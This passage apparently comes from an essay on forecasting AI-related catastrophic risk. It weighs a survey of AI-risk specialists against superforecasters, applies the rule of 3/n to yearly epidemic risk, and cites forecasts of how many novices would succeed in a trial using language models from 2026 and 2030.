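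Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk without a proven forecasting record, and that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. This doesn't mean the specialists are wrong. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, ruling out a yearly risk of 0.3 per cent would take about 1,000 years without a large human-caused epidemic. Forecasts of smaller steps are much quicker to check. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect that if somebody repeats the trial, 7 per cent of novices will succeed with language models from 2026, and 11 per cent with models from 2030.
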